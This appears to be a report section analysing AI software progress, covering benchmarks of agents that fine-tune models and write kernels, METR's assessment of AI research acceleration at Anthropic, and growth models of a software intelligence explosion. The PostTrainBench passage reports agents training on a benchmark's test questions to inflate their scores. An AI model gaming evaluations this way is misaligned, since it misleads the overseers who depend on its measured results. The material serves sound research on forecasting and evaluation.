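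Most of this comes from newer chips. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) explains that inference performance can improve much more than raw arithmetic speed. More memory is one likely reason. Epoch AI lists 13.4 terabytes for a rack of Nvidia's GB200 chips and 20.7 for a rack of GB300s, and the extra memory can hold the stored attention results of more agents at once. The size of the improvement also depends on the model, number format and speculative decoding settings used in the test, so better inference software can affect it too.

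### How the series count gains twice

The product of these yearly factors (5 for training compute, 10 for training efficiency, 13 for prices and 4.6 for agent capacity) is meaningless as a measure of AI improvement, because the series share many of the same gains. It comes to about 3,000-fold a year.

Better training makes models cheaper to run as well as cheaper to train. If training efficiency rises tenfold, a developer can reach the same ability with a tenth of the training compute. Under the Chinchilla rule, the number of weights and the number of training tokens would each shrink by the square root of 10. With fewer weights to use, every token would take 3.2 times less computation. Chips also deliver 1.49 times as much performance per dollar each year, according to Epoch AI. Together these explain a factor of 4.7 of the 13-fold fall in price, and leave 2.8 for inference software, competition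 and everything else. Multiplying 10 by 13 counts the 3.2 twice. (The overlap is larger if the developer makes the model smaller still and trains it on more text.)

Distillation adds an apparent gain in training efficiency that comes from leaving out the teacher model's compute. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the abilities of its teacher, BERT, and took 3% of the compute. Training both models took 103% of BERT's compute, but a graph that counts only DistilBERT's share shows a thirtyfold gain in efficiency. Epoch AI adds that distillation lets a developer reach existing abilities with less compute but doesn't make new ones reachable. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that distillation is also the main reason for the threefold yearly fall in inference costs that Gundlach and colleagues attribute to algorithms. If so, the same distilled models increase the measured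 gains in both the catch-up estimates and the price series.

Benchmark scores often reflect prompts and thinking time, and on agent benchmarks they also reflect the scaffold. When a reasoning model matches an old score with less training compute, the estimate of training efficiency includes the benefit of its longer answers, but only the price series includes their cost. Ho's best guess of 10 already covers post-training, so multiplying it by Anthropic's informal factor of 3 for post-training enhancements would count those gains twice.

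Several series also include hardware gains. Training compute grows 5-fold a year while training costs grow 3.5-fold, and most of the difference comes from better chips, which also lower prices and raise agent capacity. Even inside a company, the line between hardware and software gains is unclear. Suppose a lab's chips run at 60% of their peak speed, a larger cluster cuts this to 40%, and engineers bring it back to 60%. They might report a 1.5-fold software gain, but the figure for compute growth is already calculated as if the chips had stayed at 60%. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, may have included gains like this when he guessed in 2025 that software progress was worth about a 4-fold gain a year.

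That guess is close to the 2.8 of Ho and colleagues and the 3 of Gundlach and colleagues, but the three numbers can't be used to confirm one another. The guess seems to cover training together with some hardware-specific work, Ho and colleagues' number only pre-training, and Gundlach and colleagues' number only inference.

To avoid double counting, a forecaster must first choose what to predict. The price series is enough to predict how much work of a fixed difficulty a budget will buy, since it already includes better chips, smaller models and faster serving. For the ability of the best model, the forecaster should use the growth rates of training compute and training efficiency, which multiply to a factor of 50 a year on Epoch AI's figures. This combined rate is probably too high for the frontier if distillation inflates the efficiency estimate, and it would fall by more than a factor of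 5 if training compute stopped growing.

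## Tests and company reports of AI improving AI software

People did nearly all of the research during most of the years those growth rates cover. AI agents now write much of the code at the leading companies. If they can also find better training methods and faster inference code, software may start to improve more quickly. Most public tests measure only local gains, such as how much faster an agent can make one program run, and not whether models improve more in a year than they used to.

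### Agents that fine-tune other models

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on fine-tuning small models. For each run, an agent gets a base model (one with only pre-training), a target benchmark, internet access and ten hours on one H100 chip, but no starter code or training data. It may not train on the test questions or submit a different model. Another language model checks for both, and a run that breaks the rules gets the base model's score. Each agent works on all 28 combinations of four base models and seven benchmarks. The full set costs up to $840 in chip time, plus $600 to $750 to use Claude Opus 4.6.

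In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to teach a Gemma model with 4 billion weights to write short Python functions. Claude first trained the model on 203,178 examples, but the job timed out after nearly six hours, 38% of the way through. Claude cut the data to 20,000 examples, found a missing configuration file and then trained again on 30,000. Gemma's score rose from 0% to 37.3%, and the model calls cost $4.62.

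The human baseline consists of the developers' official fine-tuned releases of the models. Claude Opus 4.6 was the best agent in the March 2026 results. The table averages these results over the four base models.

| Test | Base model | Base model with solved examples | Fine-tuned by Opus 4.6 | Official version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL (calling functions) | 1.5 | 1.7 | 75.9 | 85.0 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 20.4 | 45.0 | 41.0 | 87.0 |
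| HumanEval (Python functions) | 12.8 | 31.5 | 24.7 | 71.5 |
| GPQA (science) | 8.5 | 22.6 | 25.5 | 36.2 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 9.5 | 19.1 | 18.8 | 43.3 |
| ArenaHard (creative writing) | 1.3 | 7.2 | 7.8 | 70.2 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 1.7 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 29.2 |
| Weighted average | 7.5 | 18.1 | 23.2 | 51.1 |

The agent closed 36% of the gap between the base models and the official versions. But putting solved examples in the prompt, with no training, closed about a quarter of it. The agent's lead of 5.1 points over that prompt comes entirely from the function-calling test. On the other six tests together, its models did slightly worse than the untrained models with examples. Base models often fail because they answer in the wrong format, which a prompt can fix as well as fine-tuning can.

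Newer agents do much better. *TrainExplorer* (November 2026) reports results for three of the four base models. On Qwen3-4B, GPT-5.6 Sol, working in Codex, raised the average from 4.5 to 36.5, closing 79% of the gap to the official version's 44.8. Function calling accounts for only about a fifth of the gain. GPT-5.5 reached 27.5 in the same scaffold. Results for one base model aren't strictly comparable with the March averages, but they are consistent with HarnessOpt-Bench, where newer models were also better at improving scaffolds. Creative writing was still far behind the official version, at 13.6 against 49.2.

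The agent's scaffold also affects its score. In Rank and colleagues' table, GPT-5.1 Codex Max scores 19.7 in Codex and 7.7 in OpenCode. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) lists several systems that have since raised scores by giving the agent a more structured way to work. It also collects practice runs that could be used to train the skill into a model's weights.

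Some agents trained models that beat the official versions on function calling. GPT-5.1 Codex Max got a Gemma model to 89%, compared with 67% for Google's own version, though Google was training a general assistant and the agent had only one test to optimise for. Cheating was also easiest on this test, because the public copy of its questions is labelled "train". GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained three of the four base models on those questions. Flagged runs lost their scores, but Rank and colleagues warn that the checker can miss violations. Claude Opus 4.6 had 12 flags in 84 runs. Rank and colleagues suggest that more capable agents cheat more, yet Gemini 3.1 Pro came second overall and had no flags.

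### Faster low-level code

A kernel is a small program that does one calculation on a GPU. KernelBench (2025) gives a model 250 pieces of reference code from PyTorch, the standard software for building neural networks, and asks for kernels that do the same job faster than this human baseline. Scores depend heavily on how strictly the test checks the results. *The FM Agent* (2025) tightened the allowed numerical error from 0.01 to 0.0001 and timed each kernel 128 times instead of 10, after 32 warm-up runs instead of one.

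A fast kernel may be of little use if the program rarely runs it. Doubling the speed of a kernel that takes up 5% of the running time saves only 2.5% of the total. *Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?* (2026) introduces a successor benchmark, Atrex-Bench, that takes its tasks from records of real use and weights each by its share of the running time.

Anthropic runs a related test on every new model and reports the results in *When AI builds itself*. The model gets code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a speed-up of 4 times. Anthropic cautions that the speed-up depends on how slow the starting code is and shouldn't be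 read as a speed-up of real training.

Google has published figures for code it actually uses. Google DeepMind (2025) introduced AlphaEvolve in May 2025. The system has Gemini models propose changes to a program, scores the results automatically and builds on the best versions. According to Google Cloud, AlphaEvolve made an important kernel in Gemini 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. The kernel must therefore have taken up only 4% or 5% of the training time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved no more than that. AlphaEvolve also found a better way of scheduling jobs, which recovered 0.7% of Google's computing resources worldwide.

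A 1% saving is worth a lot of money at Google's scale, but it is small next to the usual pace of progress. If training efficiency triples each year, as in the lower estimates, ordinary research saves 1% about every three days.

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), a follow-up a year later, describes wider use but gives no new figure for Gemini's training. AlphaEvolve had become a regular tool for designing Google's AI chips, and one of its circuits went into the next generation. In two days it found better rules for what to keep in a cache, work that had previously taken people months. Klarna, a payments company, used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models. That far exceeds Google's 1% gain, probably because Google's engineers had left less to fix.

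Li and colleagues' agents more than doubled the speed of one model through better speculative decoding. Like all of these systems, they had the advantage that a computer can measure speed and check correctness automatically. AI seems to help most at present with work that can be tested this way.

### Autoresearch

Agents can also search for better training methods. In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy had a coding agent look for improvements to nanochat, which he had already tuned carefully. Fortune (2026) reports that the agent ran 700 experiments over two days and found 20 changes that helped. Most were corrections to details. *The Dawn of Autonomous ML* lists a missing multiplier that had made the model's attention too diffuse, an attention window that was too narrow, and poorly chosen optimiser settings.

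The agent worked for two days on a 12-layer version of nanochat. According to gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026), the improvements added up and carried over to a 24-layer version. Together, they cut the time needed to match GPT-2 from 2.02 to 1.80 hours, or 11%, an average of about 0.6% per change. At the 1.9-fold yearly software gain suggested for nanochat, that much progress would take about two months.

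The agent might not be able to repeat this every two days. The easiest corrections come first, and adlrocha's *Auto-research* reports that Karpathy called such results "fragile" because some gains from one session failed to appear in the next. With hundreds of experiments scored on the same validation data, some changes will look good by luck. The gains carried over to 24 layers, which is some reassurance that they weren't just luck, but both models are tiny by current standards.

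In a more ambitious project at Anthropic, Claude agents studied whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one, and designed all the experiments themselves. In 800 hours of combined work, costing about $18,000, they closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers had closed 23% in about a week. The agents' method did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

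### Why faster parts may not speed up the whole

Suppose a research project takes 100 days: 30 writing code, 50 waiting for experiments, and 20 reviewing work and deciding what to try next. If agents make the coding 8 times as fast, the project takes 73.75 days, which is 1.36 times as fast. Even if coding took no time, the project would be only 1.43 times as fast. The same limit applies when an agent generates tokens faster but its tests still take as long to run.

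The extra code also needs checking. If review and decisions now take 30 days instead of 20, most of the saving in coding time remains, but the project is only 1.19 times as fast as before. Human code review has become a bottleneck at Anthropic, and staff now have more ideas than they can pursue. An automatic reviewer helps, but a retrospective analysis found that it would have caught only about a third of the bugs behind past claude.ai failures.

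Deciding what to try is the hardest part to hand over to AI. Anthropic asked models to suggest a next step at 129 points where a researcher had gone down an unhelpful path, without showing them what came later. Claude Mythos Preview's suggestion was better than the researcher's 64% of the time, up from 51% for Claude Opus 4.5. In another 127 cases, where the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time.

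Gains in training and inference efficiency can shorten the waiting time, which is the largest item. If better low-level code made every experiment in the example twice as fast, on top of the faster coding and with no extra review, the project would take just under 49 days, about half the original time. AlphaEvolve's 1% gain is far smaller than a doubling of speed. Researchers may also use the savings to run larger experiments, which would leave the waiting time unchanged.

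### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

In the October 2026 safety report for *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google DeepMind reported "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of its AI research. Decrypt reported that month that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. It also reported that Google's internal index of model ability had risen steadily and that Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

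In an interview published on November 29, however, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). His statement and the October finding may both be true. Google released further models after the October report, and AI can do a large part of the work without raising the rate of improvement if the remaining problems are getting harder. More frequent releases also aren't the same as faster improvement. The October finding deserves more weight for the period it covers because it rests on a measured trend.

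In September, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, reports that, according to the company, agents do three days' work for every day's work its researchers do. But in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI says it expects the overall pace of progress to lag behind measures like these because research has many possible bottlenecks.

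OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) examines where agents still fall short. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports its figures. Agents completed only 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours, even though they can do some tasks that take days. They succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference. The inference result contrasts with the speed-ups from AlphaEvolve and others, probably because work on a production system seldom has a single score to improve, unlike work on a kernel.

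Forecasts based on public tests can be far too high for work inside a company. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared estimates of the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time. The estimate derived from benchmark scores was 33 times the figure in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times the figure in Google's.

### Anthropic and METR's outside assessment

Anthropic reports the largest effects, though they are smaller on measures closer to actual progress. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company added to its codebase. The typical engineer was adding 8 times as many lines a day as in 2024, which Anthropic says almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that Mythos Preview let them produce about 4 times as much as they would without AI. Anthropic thinks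 this is also somewhat too high, partly because METR has found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

The best estimate is that Anthropic's models themselves are improving about twice as fast as before. For their *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data. They used Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index of model ability, which mostly reflects tasks with clear answers. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores have grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the rate of the previous 19 months, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowers the figure to 1.4.

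METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the current acceleration. It tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it, as Lorica (2026) summarises in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. A doubling on its own would be weak evidence of AI's help, because progress on Epoch AI's index had already more than doubled when reasoning models arrived, and that came from a new training method. METR also saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further over the next year, so code review at Anthropic may slow the work without preventing further acceleration.

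Outsiders can't check most of this, because Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Anthropic's public risk report in August described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. But *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below 2 and allowed that the true figure might be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator.

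The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at 2. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the company reaches it when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. In the filing for its stock-market listing, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but not on the assessment, thinks it already has. METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), calls it plausible that the models of mid-July had crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A company in this position has reasons both to overstate its progress, which attracts investors, and to understate it, since crossing a threshold brings scrutiny.

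Even full access to the data wouldn't show how much of the acceleration AI caused, because nobody knows how fast the same researchers would have worked without AI. An index of model ability also combines pre-training, fine-tuning and longer reasoning in one number, and leaves out most of the reduction in inference costs. A company could measure AI's effect more directly by randomly assigning similar projects to teams with and without agents, and comparing their progress after a few months.

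## Growth models of software progress under faster research

Software gains compound, so doubling the speed of research more than doubles the yearly gain. Suppose, for illustration, that better training makes AI systems 3 times as efficient each year and that post-training enhancements do the same. If the two are independent, efficiency grows 9-fold a year. If researchers work twice as fast on both, they fit two years of progress into one, and efficiency grows 9 × 9, or 81-fold. If they speed up only the post-training work, it grows 3 × 9, or 27-fold.

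Overlap between the gains from post-training and better training lowers all three totals. If better training would have brought two-thirds of the threefold yearly post-training gain anyway (measured in logarithms), post-training adds only a factor of 1.44 a year, the cube root of 3.

| Speed of research | Yearly total, independent gains | Yearly total, overlapping gains |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 9 | 4.3 |
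| Post-training twice as fast | 27 | 6.2 |
| Both twice as fast | 81 | 18.7 |

This overlap cuts the total by about half at the normal pace of research, and by more than three-quarters with faster research. Doubling the speed of post-training research alone also helps less, making overall progress 1.25 times as fast instead of the 1.5 times it would be with independent gains. The overlap is invented, but it removes about a third of the total on a logarithmic scale, as much as *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found when it combined changes within pre-training.

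The table assumes faster research. Growth models are meant to explain it by treating AI as both the product of the research and part of the workforce.

### Better software as a larger workforce

In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, who also led the 2023 survey of post-training enhancements, consider a scenario in which AI can do all AI research and the number of chips stays fixed. Better software then lets the same chips run more AI researchers, or more capable ones, who improve the software further. But the work gets harder as the easy improvements run out. A software intelligence explosion, meaning accelerating progress on fixed hardware, happens only if the workforce grows faster than the work gets harder.

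Their simplest example starts with one AI researcher that writes one paper a month. After two papers, the software is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two AI researchers. The table shows the next doublings in two versions of the example.

| Doubling of efficiency | AI researchers | Papers needed, fading case | Months | Papers needed, accelerating case | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
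| First | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |

The work gets harder in both cases. Progress slows if each doubling needs more than twice as many papers as the last, because the workforce has only doubled. It accelerates if each doubling needs fewer than twice as many. Taken literally, the accelerating case reaches infinite efficiency after eight months, so some limit that the example leaves out would have to stop it before then.

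The returns to software research, r, put this in one number. Each time cumulative research effort doubles, software efficiency doubles r times:

software efficiency = constant × (cumulative research effort)^r.

The next doubling of software therefore needs 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last, but the workforce doing it is twice as large, so it takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long. If r is 1, every doubling takes the same time. If r is 3, each takes 63% as long as the one before. If r is 0.7, each takes 35% longer than the one before, but progress can still be fast. If the first doubling took one month, software would improve about 30-fold in the first ten months.

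Under this definition, if software gains multiply, their values of r add, which can determine whether progress accelerates. Suppose doubling cumulative research on training improves software by a factor of 2^0.6, and doubling cumulative research on post-training improves it by 2^0.5. Neither could sustain acceleration alone, but together they give an r of 1.1. If two-thirds of the post-training gain overlaps with training, r falls to about 0.77 and progress slows.

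Eth and Davidson assume that gains from better training algorithms multiply with gains from fine-tuning, scaffolds and methods that make models think faster, such as quantisation. They suggest that counting these extra sources could raise r by up to a factor of 2. That looks optimistic, because gains from training and prompts often overlapped when researchers improved both in the same small model, and the combined speed-up from quantisation and speculative decoding was smaller than the product of their separate speed-ups.

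### Copies, speed and ability

Cheaper inference lets a company run more AI researchers or faster ones, but the two are not equally useful. Under a formula in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Houlden, 30 times as many researchers make software progress 2.8 times as fast, while researchers who think 30 times as fast make it 5.5 times as fast. Researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work, which faster thinking avoids. So two methods that cut the cost per token equally may speed up research by different amounts. Large batches produce many more tokens per chip but slow down each AI researcher, while speculative decoding can make an individual researcher faster.

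Training and post-training gains mostly make models more capable, although a developer can also use a training gain to cut costs. Eth and Davidson's examples are GPT-4, which could do more than GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was mainly cheaper. To get a single r, forecasters have to decide how many extra copies a more capable model is worth.

Davidson and Houlden treat a doubling of training efficiency as two doublings of the workforce. They base this on small-model experiments, which suggested 1.7 doublings, and studies of human productivity, which suggested 2.5. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) counts it as one doubling and calls the assumption potentially questionable. This choice alone changes r by a factor of 2.

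It may be wrong to make the conversion at all. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) points out that the conversion implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate r from past data by comparing how fast software improved with how fast research effort grew. The best-studied case is image recognition, where training efficiency doubled about every nine months from 2012 to 2022. Epoch AI measured effort in this case by the number of researchers, and its central estimate of r was 1.4, with a 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other kinds of software ranged from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems.

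Davidson and Houlden start from the figure for image recognition and adjust it step by step:

| Adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Image recognition, unadjusted | 1.4 |
| Better training also makes models more able | 2.8 |
| Post-training enhancements add further gains | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers get no larger hardware to design for | 1.7 |
| Returns worsen by the time AI can do all the research | 1.2 |

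The adjustment for post-training multiplies r by about 1.45. Davidson and Houlden chose this factor by judgement, weighing the faster thinking that post-training techniques allow against the chance that returns fall steeply while the base model stays the same. Without this adjustment, their central estimate of r would be about 0.8 instead of 1.2, and progress in the central case would slow from the start. They spread their estimate evenly on a logarithmic scale from a third to three times the central value. With that spread, dropping the post-training adjustment lowers the chance that r starts above 1 from 58% to about 41%.

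Chan and colleagues use newer estimates of r by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill for three subfields of AI. The central values are between 1.2 and 1.9, and two of the three 90% ranges extend below 1. If r stayed at the average of the three central values and nothing else slowed progress, the pace of progress would rise tenfold in about 17 months.

That calculation starts from a doubling time of 4.5 months, roughly the recent pace, so it leaves out any immediate speedup when AI takes over the research. But it overstates the gain from researchers working in parallel. The average estimates imply that doubling the number of researchers raises the speed of progress by a factor of 2.6, while most growth models assume a factor of at most 2. With the same r but a factor of 2, the tenfold rise would take about 23 months.

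Chan and colleagues list further reasons why estimates of r could be too high or too low. Most estimates leave out gains from post-training and scaffolds, which would make the estimates too low. They also come from years when compute grew rapidly, so some of the measured software gains may have depended on more chips, which would make the estimates too high. Nearly all of them measure training efficiency, but the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on inference efficiency.

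Davidson and Houlden estimate r for running costs alone. A fourfold gain in training efficiency cuts the cost of running a model of the same ability by a factor of two to four, so they reduce the r of 1.4 for image recognition to about 1. Distillation, quantisation, caching and sending easy tasks to smaller models then raise it to between 1 and 2. Cheaper inference could therefore perhaps sustain acceleration without any gain in ability, though the upper half of the range again depends on several gains combining.

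### Davidson and Houlden's simulation

The simulation begins when AI can replace every human researcher at a company with 30 equally able AI researchers, each thinking 30 times as fast. Compute stays fixed from then on. Davidson and Houlden draw four inputs at random, many times over:

| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns to software research (r) | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
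| Distance to the limits of software, in factors of ten | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Returns to parallel work (p) | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The last input means that doubling the parallel workforce multiplies the pace of progress by 2^p, or about 1.23 in the middle case. Each run then goes as follows:

1. Divide the recent doubling time of software, which the researchers put at three months, by the initial speed-up. In the middle case, the first doubling takes 11 days.
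2. Double the software and move the clock forward.
3. Multiply the doubling time by 2^(p(1/r − 1)).
4. Lower r by a fixed amount, chosen so that it reaches zero at the limits of software.
5. Repeat from step 2.

With the middle values, the second doubling takes only about 3% less time than the first. Since r falls steadily from 1.2 to zero, it drops below 1 after a sixth of the distance to the limits, or just under two factors of ten, and progress slows from then on.

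The least certain input is how far software can improve. Davidson and Houlden assume that training the first fully capable AI researcher takes about 10<sup>28</sup> operations, while a human brain performs about 10<sup>24</sup> over a lifetime of learning. That leaves about four factors of ten, with a range of two to six, before AI learns as efficiently as people. To estimate how far software could go beyond that, they list seven ways AI could learn better than a brain, including more training data (a factor of 10 to 100,000) and better-quality data (3 to 300). Multiplying all seven gives 4 to 14 factors of ten. They cut the upper figure to 10, partly because they might have counted some gains twice. The estimated limit therefore depends on whether gains from different sources multiply.

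They estimate a probability of about 60% (57% before rounding) that more than three years of AI progress would happen within one year, and about 20% (18% before rounding) that more than ten years would. "Years of progress" means overall progress at recent rates, half of which they attribute to software and half to compute, so software has to make six years of its own usual progress to count as three years of overall progress.

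Most of this result comes from the assumed initial speed-up, not from the feedback loop. If software progress jumped to its new speed and stayed there, any initial speed-up above 6 would fit three years into one, which has a probability of 60% under the assumed range. Fitting ten years into one would take a speed-up above 20, which has a probability of 17%. These probabilities are almost the same as in the full simulation, presumably because the runs that accelerate roughly balance those that slow down.

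The feedback matters more over short periods. The simulation gives a 41% chance of at least three years of progress within four months, compared with 21% at a constant speed. A variant that also simulates the gradual approach to full automation, and assumes a higher r and more distant limits, raises the chance of ten years of progress in one year to 32%.

The evidence for the initial speed-up comes largely from small surveys of researchers and from simple economic formulas. For instance, five AI researchers gave answers implying that software progress would be about 10 times as fast, or 28 times as fast when they estimated each source of speed-up separately. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower central estimate, partly because earlier AI systems would already have found some of the easy improvements.

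The simulation can't show how different software gains combine, because it treats them as interchangeable parts of one quantity, "software". Davidson and Houlden say they don't separate pre-training from post-training, or gains in ability from gains in inference. Post-training enters only through two adjustments, the factor of 1.45 in r and a shorter estimate of the recent doubling time. A scaffold that takes effect in an hour counts the same as a pre-training method that needs a three-month run if both are worth the same number of copies.

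### Gains that need a new training run

The difference in timing matters once progress is fast. A new prompt, scaffold or inference program improves every AI researcher as soon as the company installs it. Fine-tuning takes longer. A better pre-training method improves the AI researchers only after someone trains a new model with it, and frontier training runs can take three months or more.

A company can use part of each improvement to shorten the next training run. If better methods make training 30 times as efficient, it could finish a two-month run in a third of the time and use the remaining factor of 10 to train a more capable model. In a variant of their simulation, Davidson and Houlden assume that training time has to halve whenever the pace of progress doubles. In a typical accelerating case, software then has to double about six times, instead of five, before the pace doubles, but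 the chance of three years of progress in one year barely changes.

Davidson found a longer delay in a separate calculation, which assumes that training runs had not become short before full automation and that training efficiency doubles every month at first. With an initial run of 100 days, retraining makes the whole explosion take about three times as long, and it lasts more than ten months unless the other assumptions are extreme. An initial run of 30 days roughly doubles the time, to at least seven months. Davidson notes that the calculation leaves out inference efficiency and other post-training enhancements, which could allow very fast progress without a new model.

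These immediate gains may not achieve much by themselves. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, compares feedback loops by their generation time, the time it takes to go round the loop once, which is months for pre-training and can be seconds for scaffolds. But a scaffold is only a small part of what makes an AI system good at research, so Ord expects an agent that keeps redesigning its own scaffold to soon stop improving unless the model changes too. The small gains from good starting scaffolds in HarnessOpt-Bench are consistent with this prediction.

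Ord also shows that no feedback loop can reach infinity in a finite time unless its generation time shrinks towards zero. In Eth and Davidson's accelerating example, the doublings take 2, 1.5 and 1.1 months, and each later one is shorter still. If no round of research could take less than a month, and each round still doubled efficiency, progress would stop accelerating and settle at one doubling a month, or about 4,000-fold a year. Ord considers it plausible that progress would follow a pattern like this, with a period of acceleration as AI takes over the work, then steady growth at machine speed, and finally a plateau.

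### Experiments need compute

AI researchers need chips to test their ideas, and these models hold the number of chips fixed. How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution between compute and research labour, which measures how easily one can replace the other. If it is above 1, enough labour can make up for a shortage of compute. If it is below 1, fixed compute limits what any amount of labour can achieve.

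Davidson and Houlden set the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute to 1. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes an objection from Epoch AI, which cites an estimate of 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing. With that elasticity and equal weight on labour and compute, even infinitely many AI researchers could produce only about five times as much research as the original staff.

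Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute in AI research itself. They used the wages, headcounts, chip prices and estimated compute of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. If companies used much more compute per employee when labour became more expensive relative to compute, the two are good substitutes. This method gave an elasticity of 2.58, high enough for an explosion if r is also above 1.

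They then changed one assumption, to reflect that researchers may need experiments nearly as large as the company's biggest models, because results from small models don't always hold for large ones. The relevant input is then the number of such experiments the company has enough compute to run, which doesn't rise when algorithms improve. An efficiency gain that reduces the compute needed for each experiment also lets the company train a more capable frontier model, which the next experiments have to match. Under this assumption, the estimated elasticity was −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, adding researchers without adding experiments would achieve nothing.

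The data can't show which version is right. There are only 27 observations, one per company and year, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training. That ratio comes from a report about OpenAI in 2024. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate for the same company and year in which experiments took 90% of research and development compute and final training runs took 10%. Assuming the wrong ratio wouldn't bias the result if the true ratio stayed constant, because the method depends on changes over time, but changes in the true ratio could distort the result badly.

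Eth and Davidson reply that AI researchers could get more out of each experiment by designing it better, removing bugs beforehand and stopping it once the result is clear. They could also extrapolate from small experiments, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models with less than a thousandth of its compute. But in Whitfill and Wu's equations, a fixed ability to extrapolate multiplies the number of useful experiments only once, so the bottleneck returns unless extrapolation keeps improving.

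Eth and Davidson also reply that research could move to prompts, scaffolds and fine-tuning, which need less compute to test. This is more convincing for prompts and scaffolds than for fine-tuning, because reinforcement learning has become a major expense since they wrote. Searching for better scaffolds also uses compute, though a test takes hours instead of months.

### Gains that depend on scale or run into a ceiling

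Some past software gains, such as the switch to Transformers, would have been much smaller without growing compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* argues that earlier analyses of a software intelligence explosion ignored such gains and so overlooked a compute bottleneck. It adds that some of them also underestimated software progress, and that correcting this makes an explosion look more likely. Davidson and Houlden do allow for fixed hardware when they reduce r from 3 to 1.7, but they base that reduction on image recognition, where measuring progress at a fixed level of ability gives a doubling time of 16 months instead of 9. The correction for language models could be quite different.

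Diminishing returns also apply within each kind of gain. Suppose post-training could improve a given base model by a factor of 10 at most. If researchers improved it by a factor of 3 a year, they would reach that ceiling in about two years, or in about one year at twice the speed. After that, further gains would have to come from training. Faster post-training research would bring the improvement forward by a year but wouldn't make it larger, unless a new base model raised the ceiling.

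*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calls such episodes growth spurts and gives two causes. One is a low ceiling on improvement. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. The other is reliance on a second process that AI doesn't improve, which limits the total gain just as slow experiments limit a project even when coding gets faster.

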